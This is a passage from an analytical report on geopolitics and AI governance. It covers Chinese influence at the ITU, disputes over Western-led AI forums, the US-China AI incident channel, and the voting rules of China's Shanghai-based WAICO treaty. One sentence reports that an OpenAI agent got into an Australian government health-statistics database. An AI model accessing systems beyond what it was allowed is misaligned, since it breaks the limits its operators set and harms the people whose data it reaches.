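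In April 2021, 19 European states and the European Union proposed abandoning the draft (ITU, *F.FRAVSReqs*, 2021). The ITU stopped work on it that month and lists it as discontinued. Work on the best-known example behind the American complaint had therefore ended more than four years before the administration published the Action Plan.

The 2020 meeting that disagreed about facial recognition did complete less controversial standards, for software-defined cameras and mobile surveillance units, and the 2022 meeting completed several more. Work on recognising vehicles in surveillance video, led by the two editors of the facial recognition draft and a third, began in 2018 and was still unfinished in 2024, according to ITU's *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2018). Chinese companies clearly have a lot of influence over this small part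 of the ITU, but camera standards aren't sinister in themselves, and other bodies write them too. ITU's *Intelligent visual systems and services* lists ONVIF, an industry forum that Swedish, German and Japanese companies founded in 2008 and that had released dozens of specifications by 2020.

The companies may also have had little need for the ITU. The South China Morning Post cited a September 2019 report by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, which found that Chinese firms supplied AI surveillance technology in 63 countries. They made those sales without an ITU standard for facial recognition. A standard might have helped them sell more, particularly if it matched their own products, but price and Chinese loans probably mattered more to most buyers.

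Counts of Chinese proposals can also exaggerate China's influence. In October 2025 the state newspaper China Daily ran an article headlined *New ITU-T international standard approved* (Zhuang and Guo, 2025) about a data security text led by a branch of China's state electricity company, but the study group had only agreed to start work on the text.

### The New IP proposal

In September 2019 China's industry ministry joined the equipment maker Huawei and two state-owned phone companies in a more ambitious proposal. They asked the ITU to begin designing "New IP", a successor to the Internet Protocol, the rules computers use to address and forward data. Huawei argued that the existing protocol could not guarantee the timing that remote surgery or holographic calls would need.

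Critics worried that the design would make it easier for network operators, which in many countries are state-owned, to identify users and cut them off. Huawei denied that it had designed New IP for control. Critics also worried that the work would take place at the ITU, where governments have the last word, instead of at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open group of engineers that maintains the current protocol and gives governments no votes.

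The IETF told the ITU in March 2020 that it saw no need for a new design because engineers could extend the existing protocols. The United States, European governments and many companies also objected, and ITU members never agreed to develop New IP. Its backers later reintroduced some of the ideas as smaller proposals under other names, which are harder for opponents to track.

A Chinese ministry co-sponsored New IP, which makes it better evidence than the facial recognition draft that the Chinese state wanted to use the ITU for its own ends. Both proposals failed while the ITU had a Chinese secretary-general. Opponents could block each proposal because adoption required consensus, but they first had to notice it and send people to argue against it.

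### Houlin Zhao as secretary-general

Houlin Zhao, a Chinese engineer who had worked at the ITU since 1986, led it from 2015 to 2022. Members elected him twice, both times unopposed. The secretary-general manages the budget and staff but does not approve standards. Chaesub Lee of South Korea ran the standardization bureau throughout Zhao's two terms.

The complaints about Zhao mostly concern what he said. In April 2019, while the United States was urging its allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks, he told reporters that nobody had proved the accusations about its equipment. He said Huawei should have an equal chance to bid and that blacklisting it without evidence was unfair. Governments that excluded Huawei were mainly worried about what China might order it to do in future, which a lack of past evidence could not rule out. The head of a telecommunications agency can reasonably support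 equal treatment of suppliers, but Zhao had no need to comment on members' security decisions, and by doing so he favoured a company from his own country.

He also praised the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure loans and construction abroad, and the ITU signed a cooperation agreement under it in 2017. This is weaker evidence of partiality because many UN officials did the same. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), then led by an Australian, signed a similar agreement that year, and Secretary-General António Guterres praised the programme at forums in Beijing.

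Critics have much stronger evidence in the case of Wu Hongbo, a Chinese diplomat who headed the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs until 2017. He later said on Chinese state television that he had ordered security officers to remove the Uyghur leader Dolkun Isa from a UN meeting, and that Chinese nationals in the UN should defend their country's interests when its sovereignty was at stake. This is very hard to reconcile with Article 100 of the UN Charter, under which staff answer only to the organization. But it doesn't show that Zhao or any other Chinese official acted the same way.

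### Four agencies, then one

Around 2020 Chinese nationals led four of the UN's 15 specialized agencies. No other country led more than one.

| Agency | Chinese head | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| UN Industrial Development Organization | Li Yong, 2013–2021 | Gerd Müller, Germany |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Fang Liu, 2015–2021 | Juan Carlos Salazar, Colombia |
| ITU | Houlin Zhao, 2015–2022 | Doreen Bogdan-Martin, United States |
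| Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) | Qu Dongyu, since 2019 | Term ends in 2027 |

ICAO's record is the hardest for China's defenders to explain. In January 2020, under its Chinese secretary general, Fang Liu, the agency blocked Twitter users who criticised its exclusion of Taiwan. ICAO had let Taiwan attend its assembly in 2013 but excluded it in 2016, a year before the WHO did the same. The exclusion has continued under Liu's successor, Juan Carlos Salazar. As at the WHO, China's diplomatic support among member states mattered more than the nationality of the agency's head.

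China's candidate won the FAO's top post in June 2019 with 108 of 191 votes. The EU-backed French candidate got 71 and the US-backed Georgian candidate got 12. Journalists reported that China had cancelled about $78 million of Cameroon's debt shortly before Cameroon's candidate withdrew, though nobody has proved that China did so in exchange for the withdrawal. Western disunity didn't decide the result, since the two rivals together had only 83 votes.

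In March 2020 Wang Binying, a Chinese deputy head of WIPO, ran to lead the agency, which handles international patent applications. The United States campaigned hard against her, arguing that a country it accused of stealing trade secrets should not run the agency. Its objection was to her government, as Wang herself had spent decades at WIPO. Daren Tang of Singapore beat her by 55 votes to 28 in the final round of the nominating committee's vote.

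At the ITU's conference in Bucharest in September 2022, Bogdan-Martin, an American who had run its development bureau, beat Rashid Ismailov of Russia, a former Huawei executive, by 139 votes to 25. Industry officials had expected her to win but not by so much, according to Communications Daily's *American Bogdan-Martin Elected as First Woman to Lead ITU* (2022). Some commentators treated the election as a choice between an open internet and one under government control. Because Russia had invaded Ukraine seven months earlier, the result is weak evidence of how a Chinese candidate would have done.

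### The Doha elections of November 2026

The ITU's members elect five top officials every four years, whereas most UN agencies elect only one. In Doha they re-elected Bogdan-Martin, who ran unopposed, with 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. Seizo Onoe of Japan, also unopposed, won a second term as head of the standardization bureau, as 日本時事新聞's *ITU電気通信標準化局長に尾上誠蔵氏が再選 2030年末まで2期目* (2026) reported. Eric Fournier of France will run the radio bureau, and Nele Leosk of Estonia unseated Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe as head of the development bureau.

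The race for deputy secretary-general was much closer. Adel Darwish of Bahrain got 54 votes in the early rounds, at first fewer than Carlos Baigorri of Brazil. Some of Baigorri's supporters then moved to a candidate from the Bahamas, Baigorri dropped out, and Darwish won the last round with 90 of 177 votes, according to TeleSemana's *Adel Darwish es elegido secretario general adjunto de la UIT* (2026). Such shifts between rounds suggest bargaining among many governments more than control by one bloc.

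China took none of the five posts but won seats on the ITU's 48-member Council, which controls the budget, and on the 12-member Radio Regulations Board, which interprets the binding rules on frequencies and satellites. The United States also has seats on both. Russia lost both races, receiving 72 votes for the Council and 58 for its Board candidate, according to EconoTimes' *Russia Fails to Win ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board Seats* (2026).

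Alexander, a former US official who managed the end of American oversight of ICANN, concludes that democratic nations now control the ITU's leadership. Democracies hold four of the five posts, and the fifth is held by Bahrain, a monarchy whose king appoints the government. African countries hold none. A Chinese or African diplomat could fairly ask why people who were alarmed by Chinese leadership of four UN agencies are reassured when the United States and its allies hold four ITU posts.

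Alexander also thinks arguments over who governs the internet are fading at the ITU. The conference's closing announcement left questions about the ITU's role in internet governance unresolved, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. Governments did agree to advance AI standards over the next four years.

### The reply that Western states did the same

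China's defenders answer that it won these posts by ordinary campaigning, in organizations that Western countries had long led. Much of this is true. An American ran WIPO for 24 years, and every president of the World Bank, another UN specialized agency, has been an American. Governments routinely trade votes, promise aid and lobby for their candidates, and the United States did so against Wang. If China did buy Cameroon's withdrawal, that would go beyond ordinary campaigning, but it would not explain its candidate's 108 votes.

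The Financial Times described the standards bodies IETF, IEEE and 3GPP as dominated by European and North American companies. This overstates Western dominance of 3GPP, which writes mobile phone standards and in which Huawei is a leading contributor. Still, Western firms did have a long head start, and they too write standards that suit their own products. China has said openly that it wants to use the established organizations. Its July 2025 action plan names the ITU and two other global standards bodies as places to agree on AI standards, according to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025).

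The reply is less convincing about the purpose of the standards. A Western company that steers a mobile phone standard towards its own patents makes its competitors pay more, but a standard specifying that police databases should record race could help a government persecute people, no matter who proposed it or how fairly it was adopted.

The AI standards from the ITU's 2020 and 2022 meetings cover things like benchmarks for AI chips, smart speakers and animated digital humans. None of the ITU's completed AI work resembles a safety limit on frontier models. If an international body asked a committee like the ITU's to define how to test a model for dangerous abilities, the choice of test could decide which labs passed. American labs would have good reason to send engineers, because a Chinese company could shape the text simply by being one of the few that attended.

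## Why China and Russia distrust Western-led AI forums

Chinese and Russian officials say that the United States and its allies draft AI rules in forums they control, let other countries in late or not at all, and then treat the result as a global standard. American officials make a similar accusation against Chinese companies, which they say use technical committees to write AI rules that suit them.

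China and Russia object that the G7 and the OECD write rules that outsiders may later have to follow. Strictly speaking, this isn't a complaint about capture, because both groups exist to serve their members and Western control of them doesn't go against that purpose.

### Who belongs to which forum

| Forum | Who takes part | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies | 38 members | Outside | Outside; the OECD ended membership talks in February 2022 |
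| Global Partnership on AI, part of the OECD since 2024 | 44 members, including Brazil and India | Outside | Outside |
| Hiroshima AI process, the G7's work on advanced AI | The G7 and the EU, with about 50 supporting countries | Outside | Outside; the other members suspended it from the then G8 in 2014 |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Negotiated by 46 member states, the EU and 11 other states | Outside | Outside; the Council of Europe expelled it in March 2022 |
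| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its founding in 2024 | Not a founder | Not a founder |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Britain did not invite it |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Attended but did not sign | Did not sign |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | About 60 signatories | Signed | Did not sign |

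Some Western-led AI forums are much harder to join than others. A government can sign a summit declaration if the host invites it. The Council of Europe's convention binds the states that ratify it. A state that is not a Council member and took no part in the negotiations can join only if every existing party agrees, so a single party could keep China or Russia out.

In September 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI found that the G7 countries had taken part in all seven of the non-UN AI initiatives it examined, while 118 countries, mostly in the developing world, had taken part in none. The seven were the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, the talks on the Council of Europe convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, and the Bletchley and Seoul texts.

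China and Russia were not among the 118. Both belong to the G20, whose leaders endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's in 2019, and China also signed the Bletchley Declaration. The figure supports the complaint of small developing countries much better than that of China and Russia, which often speak for them.

The count is also out of date. In February 2026, nearly 90 governments and organizations, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi AI summit, though roughly 100 UN members had not. Every UN member can now take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but that forum is for discussing policy. Very few governments take part in the safety institutes' work comparing ways of testing frontier models.

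### China's case

President Xi Jinping announced China's main statement on AI governance in October 2023, at the opening of a forum on the Belt and Road Initiative, according to *Chinese Ambassador to the UK Zheng Zeguang Publishes an Article* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023). The United States had tightened its limits on AI chip sales to China the day before, and the Bletchley summit followed two weeks later.

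Much of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) would fit in a British or American document. In it, China calls for tests matched to the level of risk, AI that people can monitor and trace, and human control at all times. ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* notes this resemblance but argues that China was also using the language of safety to protect its sovereignty and its access to technology.

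China argues that every country should be equally free to build and use AI, whatever its size, power or political system. It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold others back. It also opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", the usual diplomatic term for sanctions and export controls. It supports talks within the UN on a new international institution to govern AI.

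China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in December 2024 that AI was not a pie for a small group to divide and that a small number of countries should not determine how the world governs it, according to *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024), a report in the state newspaper China Daily.

China's tone had softened by July 2025. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) calls for countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers" but does not mention exclusive groups or coercive measures. China wants the UN to be the "main channel" for digital governance, with respect for national sovereignty. It also proposes joint laboratories, shared information about safety risks, and platforms for mutual recognition of safety assessments. The plan came out three days after the Trump administration's own, and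 Beijing probably welcomed the contrast.

In September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu welcomed the UN's new Panel and Dialogue as a significant step forward (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). China and Zambia also lead a group of governments at the UN interested in building AI capacity. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, addressed the group in May 2026 (Fu, *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*).

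China signs Western-led texts when they are general and non-binding, as at Bletchley and Paris, and stays away from others. It also has its own alternatives, the newest of which is the AI organization founded by treaty in Shanghai.

### Russia's case

Russia has less choice than China. Western governments shut it out of most of these forums because it annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, not because of AI. It therefore works through the UN and through BRICS, a group that also includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa.

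In a July 2025 statement from Rio de Janeiro, BRICS leaders called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance and defended each state's right to regulate AI under its own laws. Russia and China are not alone in these preferences, since BRICS also includes Brazil and India, both democracies with good relations in the West.

Russia's own speeches are harsher. In December 2024 its UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, warned the United States against imposing rules on others while exempting itself, the state news agency TASS reported in *Russia's UN envoy criticizes US for double standards on AI technologies*. A year later the foreign ministry's board met to plan how to defend Russia's approach to AI in negotiations, and paid special attention to the new UN Panel and Dialogue, Interfax (2025) reported.

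The fullest recent statement of this distrust came from Russian deputy ambassador Alexander Repkin at the Security Council's meeting on frontier AI on 23 September 2026. According to РАПСИ, he said that Western states dominated the Council and would probably try to impose a self-interested approach there to strengthen their lead in AI. He complained that Africa, Asia and Latin America had too few seats. He also accused the West of holding closed summits on military AI without inviting most developing countries.

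Repkin wanted specialised UN bodies to do the work. His model was a Geneva-based group of government experts on autonomous weapons. Earlier that month, the group had agreed by consensus on a report containing a working definition of such weapons and terms for human control over them. He insisted that each state should decide for itself what human control means in practice.

Some of these complaints are wrong or exaggerated. Only six of the UN Security Council's 15 members in 2026 belong to NATO (Britain, Denmark, France, Greece, Latvia and the United States), so Western states have too few votes to impose a binding AI rule there, even without a Russian veto. The summits are not all closed either, since more than 90 governments attended the 2024 meeting on military AI in Seoul, which Kenya and Singapore helped to host.

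But Repkin could fairly have pointed to the guest list. According to Xinhua, France had invited four outside speakers, none representing a Chinese developer: Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN Panel, and the heads of three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face.

### How the grievances hold up

The complaint that other countries are brought in only after the rules are written is largely accurate. The G7 began the Hiroshima process in May 2023 and published a code of conduct for AI developers that October. Japan did not set up a group of supporting countries until May 2024, and these countries could endorse the code but had played no part in drafting it. At the Bletchley summit, China signed the general declaration on the first day, but it was not among the smaller group of governments that agreed with leading companies on the second day on how to test new models before release.

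Small groups agree faster, which matters because a code for developers is of little use if it appears two generations of models late. None of these texts binds outsiders. Other delegations also accused Russia of similar conduct, saying it ran parallel negotiations over its own November 2026 draft at the UN.

China is also right that some forums apply a test of values. The founders of the Global Partnership on AI committed themselves in 2020 to "shared democratic values". Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, openly presented American membership as a way to counter China, so Chinese officials who call the group ideological are repeating an American official's description. But the forums apply the test loosely, and good relations with Washington seem to matter at least as much as elections. Singapore, which one party has governed since independence, was a founder of the safety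 institutes' network.

Export controls are the hardest grievance to answer. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands later limited exports of chipmaking equipment. All three countries that imposed restrictions belong to the OECD, and the United States and Japan helped found the network of safety institutes. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that AI chips and export controls remained unresolved at the leaders' meeting in November 2026, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) mentions new American curbs that month.

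American officials argue that export controls keep powerful chips away from China's military, which is a separate aim from making models safe. An inspection system would make the two aims hard to separate. Inspectors who counted the chips in a Chinese data center would learn which restricted ones had reached it and perhaps who had supplied them. If the US Commerce Department obtained that information, China would have helped to enforce the controls against itself. China cannot consistently object to export controls on principle, since it restricted sales of rare earths in 2025 in response to American tariffs. But it could reasonably refuse inspections unless it received a firm promise about how other governments may use the results.

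The charge that safety is a pretext for keeping a lead does not fit the events of 2026 well. If the United States were using safety as a pretext, it would be pressing for strict global limits. Instead, Kratsios told the Security Council that rapid progress was no reason to pause, according to Xinhua. The administration says openly that it wants to win the AI race and has little need of a pretext. "The West" that Russia describes also had no common position. At the same meeting, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged governments to write rules together within the UN, which is close to what China had asked for in 2023.

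Russian officials have themselves treated the danger from AI as real. In September 2025, Dmitry Polyansky, then Russia's deputy UN ambassador, told the Security Council that a race to develop a technology nobody fully controls could pose existential risks, according to TASS's *Russia’s permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity*. He blamed geopolitical rivalry for the race.

### What the two governments do in practice

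China and Russia say they want inclusive bodies. They also tend to choose bodies where they can block a decision or expect to win the vote. Both have a veto in the Security Council, and China can usually count on sympathy from many developing countries in the General Assembly.

Russia objects to the Security Council as a forum for AI even though it has a veto there. The veto can block a resolution, but it could not stop France from calling a meeting, choosing the speakers and framing AI as a threat. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons suit Russia better because governments there decide by consensus, so Russia can block any outcome it does not accept. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold consultations on these weapons in New York, where Russia would have less control over the outcome. Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against the resolution.

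Repkin told the Council in September 2026 that dialogue on AI had to rest on consensus. Two months later Russia won a divided vote on its own AI text in the Second Committee. Sputnik, another state outlet, reported in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) that Chumakov said Western countries had used pretexts to delay decisions on sharing technology and on development aid. That may be true, but any government, Western or not, could say the same when it loses patience with a minority.

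China's record fits this pattern less well. It signed the Bletchley and Paris texts even though it had neither a veto nor a friendly majority at either meeting. It also accepted UNESCO's position against mass surveillance. None of these commitments was binding, so China gave up little, but it accepted language that other governments had largely shaped.

China and Russia are closer on human rights. Neither China's 2023 Initiative nor its 2025 Action Plan contains the words "human rights". China refers instead to privacy, non-discrimination and the "rights and interests" of various groups, and it opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' "social systems". A government could cite that last phrase to reject a foreign report on its facial recognition cameras. Repkin's demand that each state define human control for itself would have a similar effect, because outsiders would have no common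 standard for judging a state. Russia included a human rights clause in its November draft, but the resolution creates no body to check compliance.

Western governments might suspect that "sovereignty" is an excuse to avoid scrutiny, just as China suspects that "safety" is an excuse to deny it chips. A narrow mandate may be the practical answer for an AI body, because China has good reasons to let inspectors check whether a frontier model can help build a weapon, but almost no reason to let them report on how its police use cameras. Human rights groups would dislike this bargain, with some justification.

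### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China reached their most concrete AI agreement of 2026 outside all these forums. Xi and President Trump agreed in Beijing in May to start government talks on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a page from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University. Economic officials then met in New York to discuss sharing information on risks and giving each other early warnings, according to *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* in Hürriyet Daily News.

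On 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a bilateral channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council announced both the next day in nearly the same words, but kept the term AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that some experts thought such working groups could keep problems from escalating.

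Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 11 November that he hoped the United States and China would exchange practices for testing large models as well as warnings, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Such exchanges would let China discuss directly with the United States some of what it missed on the second day at Bletchley. But a week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

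Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control, while Trump spoke of cooperating on "super intelligence", according to the Xinhua account in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that Trump also repeated his opposition to global AI regulation and that the Chinese account describes no specific safety mechanism. Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

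A two-party channel has clear appeal for both the United States and China. Neither can be outvoted, there is no international staff to distrust, and each government decides what to report. The evidence that the United States prefers this arrangement is strong, because Kratsios rejected any drift toward global governance only two days before the White House announced the channel. The evidence about China is weaker, because China kept supporting the UN's AI bodies and building its own organization, so it may want every channel it can get.

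The agreement did not end the suspicion. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators claimed before the summit that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They expected more American controls whatever the talks produced. Rivals can evidently agree to warn each other without trusting each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their hotline.

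The channel's weakness is that a government can stay silent. China had a treaty duty to report health emergencies, yet it left the WHO to find out about the Wuhan outbreak for itself. Neither government in the channel has published a similar duty to report AI incidents, and no one else can check what they leave out.

Other countries may hear nothing about AI incidents. On the day the Security Council met, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, the Center on International Cooperation reported. As an American ally, Australia could expect a call from Washington about the next such incident, but Zambia might not get one and Russia almost certainly wouldn't. If the two governments ever used the channel to agree on rules, Fu's 2024 complaint that a small number of countries decide for everyone would apply to his own country.

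## The World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is China's alternative to the Western-led forums. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and representatives of 29 states signed its founding treaty on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). WAICO is an independent organization, not a UN agency, although its members commit it to the purposes of the UN Charter.

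### Purposes, organs and money

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has described the treaty article by article. The treaty aims to make human-centred AI available to everyone, narrow the gap in access between countries, address AI's risks jointly, and create an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for developing it. Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI.

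According to the same article, WAICO will match members that need AI products with members that can supply them, help countries build AI skills, and encourage open-source software. It will also coordinate members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards. None of these tasks involves inspecting a lab or stopping a training run. Magliveras suggests that WAICO could still produce legally binding principles without a new treaty, but that seems doubtful because its listed tasks are to coordinate and share. For now, its decisions are more likely to affect which members buy AI from each other than how frontier labs behave.

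WAICO has two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. All members sit on the Council, which elects a chair with "due regard to equitable geographical distribution". The Council may create subsidiary bodies and admit observers, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy.

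The Council sets members' annual dues using the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services, which has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. It may also consider what each member can afford. Other governments, international organizations, companies and individuals may contribute, and WAICO may earn revenue from joint projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which must not distort WAICO's purposes. That condition rules out an openly corrupt gift, but it might not stop a company from paying for a training course that uses only its own models, and donors to the WHO gained much of their influence through this kind of funding.

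A member can leave with at least one year's written notice but must still pay what it owes. This should spare WAICO the kind of dispute that followed the US withdrawal from the WHO.

### How many votes a decision needs

The Council first tries to reach consensus. If that fails "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and at least two-thirds of all members must attend. Magliveras's account implies that each member has one vote.

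Two-thirds of 29 members is 19.3, so the quorum is 20. If exactly 20 members attend and all vote, a proposal needs 14 votes. Magliveras gives 13, but that is only 65% of 20, less than two-thirds. The table repeats the calculation for the 38 states that had signed by November 2026 and for the three ratifications that would bring the treaty into force.

| Members | Quorum | Votes to pass if only a quorum attends and all vote | Votes to pass if every member votes | Votes to block if every member votes |
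|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Abstentions lower these thresholds if WAICO follows the usual UN practice, in which abstaining members count towards the quorum but not towards the majority. In a meeting of 20, one abstention leaves 19 votes, of which 13 are enough. Magliveras's figure is therefore right for a meeting of that size only if somebody abstains. If 26 of 38 members attend and eight abstain, 12 votes can pass a decision, which is less than a third of the membership.

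If 13 of the 38 members boycott a meeting, the other 25 are one short of a quorum and can't decide anything. A minority of that size that expects to lose a vote would therefore do better to stay away than to attend and abstain.

Magliveras warns that with three members, one vote could settle a question, because two members make a quorum. This could happen only if the other member present abstained. If both vote and disagree, the proposal gets 50% of the vote and fails. If all three vote, any two can overrule the third, even if the third is China.

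A very small Council could still do lasting harm. It would have to adopt rules of procedure and financial regulations, and Magliveras describes no requirement that it wait for more members first. States that ratified later would join an organization whose rules they had not voted on, and might need a two-thirds majority to change them. Those rules could determine who decides that the search for consensus has failed. If the chair could decide this after one afternoon, consensus would give a minority very little protection.

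### Signatures and ratification

Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. This brought the total to 37. SESEC's list has 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. By November, China counted 38 founding members.

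According to a Chinese estimate that SESEC cites, the first 37 countries account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. China's 1.4 billion people make up a large part of the population figure, but the list also includes Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa.

On 6 November the Standing Committee of China's legislature approved the treaty in a one-sentence decision published by Xinhua. Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China was the first country to ratify it and would welcome more members. He promised to get the organization running, with a focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries, Xinhua reported.

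One ratification is not enough, so the treaty was not in force when Guo spoke. On 15 November a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily praised China for acting in under four months and still described WAICO as being in preparation. Unless two other states have ratified since then without attracting attention, WAICO does not yet legally exist. Nobody can therefore point to a decision that China has forced on it, so the argument about capture is about how it is likely to behave.

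### Why outsiders suspect capture

China proposed WAICO, will host it and was the first to ratify it. It is also by far the strongest AI power among the signatories. SESEC's list includes no G7 country or European Union member. Israel, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, which have significant AI developers, are also missing, as is India, even though it belongs to BRICS with China and Russia. A small member that wanted a model, a data center or a training course through WAICO would usually get it from a Chinese supplier.

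SESEC leaves open whether this will produce real pluralism or whether members will in practice adopt Chinese-led standards because most of them have limited technical capacity. This resembles the concern about African states at the ITU. But the large Western companies that might send engineers to argue at WAICO would have no government of their own on its Council.

American critics also make a commercial argument. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that the spread of China's regulatory standards would make it easier for Chinese companies to export models and would raise costs for American companies. They were writing about China's AI diplomacy in general, two months before the signing. If they are right, the United States has a reason to compete with WAICO, but lost American sales would not be evidence that the organization has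 been captured.

In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Leiden University researcher Arindrajit Basu (2026) expects China to build agreement inside WAICO and then use it to coordinate positions at the UN. Basu also expects China to use WAICO to expand its network of AI cooperation centres abroad, which includes one it runs with Laos. These centres would offer real help, but a language model from a Chinese company might censor discussion of the right to protest wherever a government used it.

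The prediction about the UN is plausible, though the small number of signatories limits what China could achieve. If all 38 voted together in the General Assembly, they would still be 59 votes short of the 97 needed when every UN member votes yes or no. They also don't always vote together. Zambia signed the treaty in July but abstained in November on the Russian AI draft that China supported. The European Union and the G77 also routinely coordinate their positions before UN votes.

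This is also hard to call capture in the strict sense, because the treaty tasks WAICO with aligning governance rules and promoting convergence with the UN process. A WAICO technical standard that only Chinese products could meet would be a clearer case. It would contradict the promise of a non-discriminatory environment, and outsiders could check it by comparing the standard with the products on sale.

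Staffing is harder to judge because neither Magliveras nor SESEC mentions any rule on how the Secretariat will hire people, who may pay them, or whether they must refuse instructions from governments, as Article 100 of the UN Charter requires of UN staff. In August WAICO was still settling its leadership. The Council could adopt strict staff rules later, but if China lent most of the first employees, those employees would probably help write the rules.

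China's role as host makes these gaps more serious. WAICO's staff will live in Shanghai, and many of those hired locally will presumably be Chinese citizens with families there. China's imprisonment of Meng Hongwei, Interpol's former president, shows that an international post doesn't protect a Chinese national from the Chinese authorities. An employee who remembered that case might soften a report without being asked. An agreement with China on staff immunity would help, though it would be hard to enforce.

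### How far the replies go

WAICO's defenders can answer that China has one vote out of 38 and no veto. If every member voted, China would need 25 others to pass a proposal and 12 to block one. This is much less formal power than the United States has at the UN Security Council.

How much protection that gives depends on how the other members vote when China cares about the result. In October 2022, the UN Human Rights Council rejected a debate on Xinjiang. Of the 11 Council members besides China that later signed the WAICO treaty, nine voted with China and two, Brazil and Malaysia, abstained. If WAICO's members split in the same proportions, China would win easily. But Xinjiang is one of the subjects China cares about most, and the same governments might be less willing to side with it on a standard that tied them to expensive Chinese equipment.

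The treaty also opens membership to every state without conditions. If the 27 EU members, Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States joined, WAICO would have 69 members, and a decision with all of them taking part would need 46 votes. The present 38 members could then no longer pass anything if all the newcomers opposed it. Western governments that stay out because they fear Chinese control therefore make that control easier.

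The Council has to approve each application to join WAICO, so if all 38 members voted, 13 could keep an applicant out. Taiwan would almost certainly be excluded, because China does not recognize it as a state. If the United States joined, other members could outvote it, and it has recently left dozens of other international bodies. Magliveras doubts that WAICO's promoters care much whether Western states join.

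Guterres's presence at the signing suggests that he did not see WAICO as a threat to the UN's own work on AI, but the UN did not become a member or gain any say over WAICO's staff or decisions.

The variety of the governments that signed may be the best evidence against Chinese control. Brazil also belongs to the Global Partnership on AI, and Serbia is a candidate for EU membership. Basu wrote in May that developing countries had not endorsed the institutions China was proposing. The 38 signatures have made that statement out of date, but many of these countries still want, as Basu argued, to deal with China, Europe and the United States at once without accepting any one model. A government can sign to get training and computing power without agreeing to China's views on censorship.

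### Washington and the World Bank

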